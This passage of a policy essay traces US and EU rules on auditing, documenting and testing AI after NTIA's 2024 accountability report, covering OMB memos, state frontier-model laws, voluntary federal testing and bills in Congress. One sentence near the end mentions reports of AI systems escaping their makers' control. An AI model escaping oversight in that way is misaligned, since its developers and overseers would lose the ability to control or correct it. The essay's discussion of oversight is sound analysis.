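She answered that information makes it easier for others to impose consequences. Someone who suspects that an employer's software discriminated against them may never sue, because they cannot show that software was involved, let alone how it worked. Documentation could supply that evidence. Better records would also help federal regulators, who had recently complained that "black box" systems made it hard to judge whether companies were obeying the law. Buyers could also choose between products with better information.

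This is convincing up to a point, but it depends on agencies being able to obtain and understand the information. Goodman quoted Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who wrote in 2023 that many agencies could not make companies retain their data, code and models, or subpoena them. Many also lacked the technical skill to audit an algorithm.

### Registries, incident reports and other federal functions

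NTIA tried to fill part of that gap with recommendation 7. Regulators for health, finance or transport know their own industries, but not all of them have enough AI expertise, and a foundation model can cause problems in several industries at once. If a hospital and a bank build on the same model and the same fault causes a problem at both, each regulator sees one odd incident, but an office that receives both reports can see a pattern. Goodman wanted this kind of capacity to give sector regulators technical and legal help, and to develop baseline requirements for all industries.

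Its tasks could include maintaining a national registry of high-risk AI deployments. Microsoft had suggested that such a registry give non-specialists an overview of each system and of the steps taken to protect people's rights and safety. Federal agencies already listed their own uses of AI on a public website, and Connecticut, Texas and California had passed laws requiring inventories of systems in state government. A registry that included private companies would cover much more than these inventories.

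A second registry would hold only "disclosable" audits, so companies could presumably keep some out. In its comment to NTIA, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group had offered stricter alternatives, such as requiring auditors to report to regulators or requiring companies to respond to an audit's recommendations by a deadline. Goodman cautioned that any registry would have to avoid exposing weaknesses that attackers could use.

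The incident database would cover near misses as well as actual harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, was building an international one. In November 2023 it had released a test version of a related monitor, which drew on news reports of incidents. Such reports will miss most failures that stay inside a company. Goodman recognised that filling a database properly would take incentives or mandates for deployers and easy ways for individuals to report problems, but she did not choose between incentives and mandates.

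The new capacity could also collect periodic claim substantiation, which is regular evidence from a company that its system still performs as advertised. A vendor whose software claims to catch 95% of fraudulent payments might have to file fresh test results every year, since fraudsters change their methods. Goodman also listed pre-release review and certification of high-risk systems. Neither task appears by name in the fact sheet, where NTIA refers only to oversight of evaluation, certification, documentation and disclosure "as needed". One law firm's summary, *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, lists both among recommended "baseline requirements", which is firmer than Goodman's statement that a cross-sectoral capacity "would be useful" for such tasks.

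NTIA did not decide who would do this work. Goodman wanted the capacity "wherever housed", in existing agencies or new ones. Google DeepMind had proposed a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which a central agency such as NIST guides the sector regulators. Researchers from Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted a "meta-agency" that would write baseline safety rules itself. NIST writes standards but cannot punish companies for ignoring them, so a registry it ran would be voluntary unless Congress or a regulator made registration compulsory.

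On legal powers, Goodman said only that agencies would probably need more capacity "and possibly authorities". She urged Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up at NIST a month earlier, and a national pool of computing power and data for research. In a footnote, "without taking a position", she mentioned fees from AI companies that seek government assistance as another possible source of funding. She gave no budget for the registries or the incident database.

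### Contracting

The government can set conditions on its purchases without regulating every seller. Under recommendation 8, it "should require" suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound AI governance for any AI they use in connection with the contract or grant. This is NTIA's most direct call for a mandate outside independent evaluation. It would apply, for example, to a contractor that uses software to sort benefit claims, or a university that uses AI in federally funded research. Goodman also wanted agencies to prefer suppliers who provide enough documentation and leave buyers free to evaluate the product.

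Commenters had suggested ways to do this. Microsoft proposed that vendors of critical AI systems attest that they follow NIST's risk management framework. This would cost little, but the government would have to rely on the vendor's own claim. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted agencies to hire an independent evaluator when they buy an AI tool, as a Defense Department purchasing arrangement allows. The evaluator would work for the buyer, which would avoid much of the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. NTIA adopted neither proposal, and the meaning of "sound" governance would have depended on the standards federal agencies recognised.

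Goodman hoped that practices would spread from government suppliers to the wider economy, and saw suppliers and grantees as possible early adopters of standard disclosures. Such a spread is plausible when a vendor sells the same product to everyone, because it has already done the paperwork. But a vendor could also build a separate, well-documented version for the government and leave its commercial product unchanged. The company behind the supermarket's hiring tool would have had no duties under this recommendation if it had no federal customers or grants.

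## What governments required after the report, March 2024 to December 2026

### Rules for agencies and their suppliers in 2024

The first binding rules after NTIA's report applied to federal agencies. On 28 March 2024, a day after the report, OMB finalised guidance it had circulated in draft the previous November, as memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies had until 1 December to adopt minimum practices for any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. They had to assess the system's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have it independently evaluated.

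OMB used "independently" more loosely than Goodman did. An agency's own chief AI officer or oversight board could evaluate a system, as long as they had no direct part in developing it. A benefits agency could therefore approve its own fraud detector without showing it to anyone outside the agency. The chief AI officer could also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or interfere with critical work.

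OMB followed in September with purchasing rules, memorandum M-24-18. Agencies buying AI that affected rights or safety had to get enough documentation from the vendor to carry out the minimum practices. This was close to what NTIA wanted from federal suppliers, but Biden's executive order had already called for both memos. The rules applied to solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, and OMB replaced them less than two weeks later.

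### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

The Commerce Department also tried to turn the executive order's reporting duty into a permanent regulation. On 11 September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a rule titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule would have covered companies that were conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to start one within six months, as well as owners of very large computing clusters. The bureau expected it to apply to no more than 15 companies.

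Under the rule, those companies would have notified the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then have sent questions about their training, security and red-teaming results, which they would have had 30 days to answer. The public would not have seen the answers, and the developers could have done all the testing themselves, with no independent check on what they told the government.

President Trump revoked the executive order that had told the bureau to write the rule on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalised it. The Defense Production Act, which Biden had used as the legal basis, is still law, so a later president could try to impose a similar rule.

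### Voluntary testing by the AI Safety Institute

Outside testing of the most capable models began without any legal requirement. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that Goodman had urged Congress to fund, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results.

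These evaluations were independent in NTIA's sense, and the developers did not choose an auditor from a competitive market. But the institute could not require a third company to sign, and it could not delay a release if it found a problem.

### What changed and what survived in 2025

Trump's revocation of the executive order did not immediately end OMB's rules, because Congress had separately required guidance on agencies' use of AI. On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced both memos. The new guidance on use, M-25-21, merged the rights and safety categories into a single "high-impact" category and gave agencies a year to comply. As under the Biden rules, agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, offer people a way to appeal where appropriate, and have each system reviewed by someone who did not help develop it. The reviewer can still work for the same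 agency.

The new purchasing memo, M-25-22, puts more weight on competition and on buying American AI. OMB addressed documentation again on 11 December 2025 in M-26-04, which implements Trump's order against "woke" AI in government. An agency buying a large language model must now obtain from the vendor at least an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more about training and evaluations when a use calls for it, but OMB advises them not to demand sensitive technical details such as model weights.

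NTIA had treated model cards as a subject for guidance, but they now became a condition of selling language models to the government. The condition is easy to meet because most large developers already publish cards, and the 2025 transparency index found that these cards often leave out a model's size and the make-up of its training data.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI became the industry's main government contact for testing. It focused on foreign models and on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It could sign voluntary agreements with developers, test their models and write voluntary standards. Like its predecessor, it had no power to demand access to a model, fine a company or stop a release.

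### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

With no federal mandate, states had begun to write their own AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that aimed to stop them. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over these laws and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. The list had to include any law that might violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information.

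The order required NTIA to put financial pressure on the states. Within the same 90 days, the agency had to publish conditions for the money left over in its rural broadband programme. States with laws on the Commerce Department's list would lose access to funds not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allowed. NTIA had recommended more disclosure by AI companies less than two years earlier, and it now had to help penalise states for some of the laws that required it.

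The 90 days ended on 11 March 2026. On 30 June NTIA's new head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that guidance on about $20 billion in delayed broadband funds would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In November California accepted $1.4 billion from the programme while standing by its net neutrality laws, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. Johnson's *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (2026) reported that the programme forbids such laws. Although the dispute is about internet providers, not AI, it suggests a state may take the money and leave the federal government to enforce the conditions.

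The order gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) 90 days after the Commerce Department published its list to begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. The FCC regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, so its authority over AI developers is doubtful. In October 2026 the states were still setting the disclosure rules for frontier developers, which build the most capable models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".

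The administration moved faster in court. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's AI law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that a federal court temporarily blocked Colorado from enforcing the law on 27 April 2026.

### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado's original law, passed in 2024, would have come closest to NTIA's idea of regulating high-risk uses. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, and it required annual impact assessments, which companies could do themselves. The legislature replaced it before it took effect, and the new law drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027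 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that materially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. If the supermarket chain in the earlier example were hiring in Colorado, the vendor would have to tell it what the scoring tool was for, what kinds of data had trained it and where it should not be used. The chain would probably learn that the tool was built for office staff. The chain would have to tell applicants about the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain what part the score played. A rejected applicant could correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

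Nobody would have to check whether women passed at 70% of the men's rate. State discrimination law still applies, and the chain must keep records of its compliance for three years, so an applicant who sued might have more evidence than before. But only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix any fixable problem. Penalties are up to $20,000 per violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. New York City's experience with its hiring-audit law suggests this is too little to find employers who ignore the rules.

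### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

The laws on frontier developers apply based on a model's computing power instead of its use. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a broader bill in 2024 because it set strict standards by model size without enough regard for whether systems were used in high-risk settings. He signed a narrower one, SB 53, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

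New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now largely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The original bill would have made large developers hire third-party auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

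The remaining duty is to disclose how outside evaluation is used. Under the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, the developer must also say how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company that used none could presumably comply by saying so.

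Each framework has some legal force because the state can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, so a company that promises outside testing must carry it out. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company in this group, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of frontier developers and sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, gave technical advice on the bill.

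| Law | Outside evaluation | Public disclosure | Reports to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Not required; large developers must describe any use of third-party assessors | Safety framework from large developers; transparency report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use of models |
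| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Not required; same duty to describe third-party assessment | Much the same as California | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours; regular summaries of risks from internal use; ownership statement every two years |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 unless a court delays it | Not required | Notices and explanations to the people affected; developers' documents go to deployers, not the public | No regular reports |
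| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit of frontier developers | Safety framework, transparency reports and audit results | Incident reports |

New York exempts the incident reports from public records requests. From 2028, the new office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals. The state will therefore have a small incident database, but other companies and researchers will learn little about any single failure.

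California has since started to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The registry must open by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits that companies need to comply with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both bills. They were opposed by BSA, the software trade association that had told NTIA that companies should assess themselves. BSA argued that the bills would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

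Illinois and California are in effect testing Goodman's argument about "forcing functions" in opposite ways. Illinois has created demand for frontier audits before an established profession exists to do them, while California is setting standards for auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire any. Thorough first audits in Illinois would support her view that a mandate can build the market, while superficial ones would support the companies that told NTIA the field was too immature.

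### The European Union

The European Union has gone further than any US government in giving a regulator power to inspect general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts as evaluators, and it requires providers of the most capable models to test those models and report serious incidents. The EU deferred the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. Even then, vendors of hiring tools will generally be able to assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

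### Federal testing since June 2026

The Trump administration took a new interest in testing in 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber showed that models could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

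The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to its first trusted partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but the White House postponed the signing over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* rules out using its testing provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump's order offers the government access only to models that developers choose to submit, while Biden's required reports but no access to the models.

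Outsiders can't judge how good the testing is. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense because a detailed list of hacking tasks would help attackers, but that is a weaker reason to hide who does the testing and what happens after a bad result.

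The NSA sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency checks for mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposed adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, so they would avoid the conflict of interest that worried NTIA's commenters. Agencies would still make the final decision.

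The director of CAISI, the government's civilian AI testing centre, lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and a replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think the centre could gain influence and money.

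NIST, its parent body, has continued some public work. In July it announced a platform that grades models in selected areas using data exclusive to the programme (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Companies' own results are weaker evidence because the test questions may overlap with the training data, a problem that questions developers have not seen would avoid.

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether they complied. In December 2026 federal law still did not require frontier developers to submit their models to outside evaluation or publish model cards.

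### Proposals before Congress

Several proposals would change that. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed an AI licensing agency in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027. According to Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would set up a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. Companies are asking for federal rules too. When Newsom signed the California audit bills, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

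Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a more demanding scheme in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside their labs, much as the New York Fed places staff inside banks. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In 2023, Anthropic had asked NTIA for mandatory adversarial testing of models before release.

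David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that leading companies will help write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Engine gave NTIA a similar warning about licensing. The concern is reasonable because a company with billions in revenue can host evaluators far more easily than a startup. But the waiting period would hold back the leading labs most, because they are the ones building much stronger models. Congress could limit the risk by exempting small developers, as California and New York do for their main duties, and by keeping companies from choosing or paying their own evaluators.
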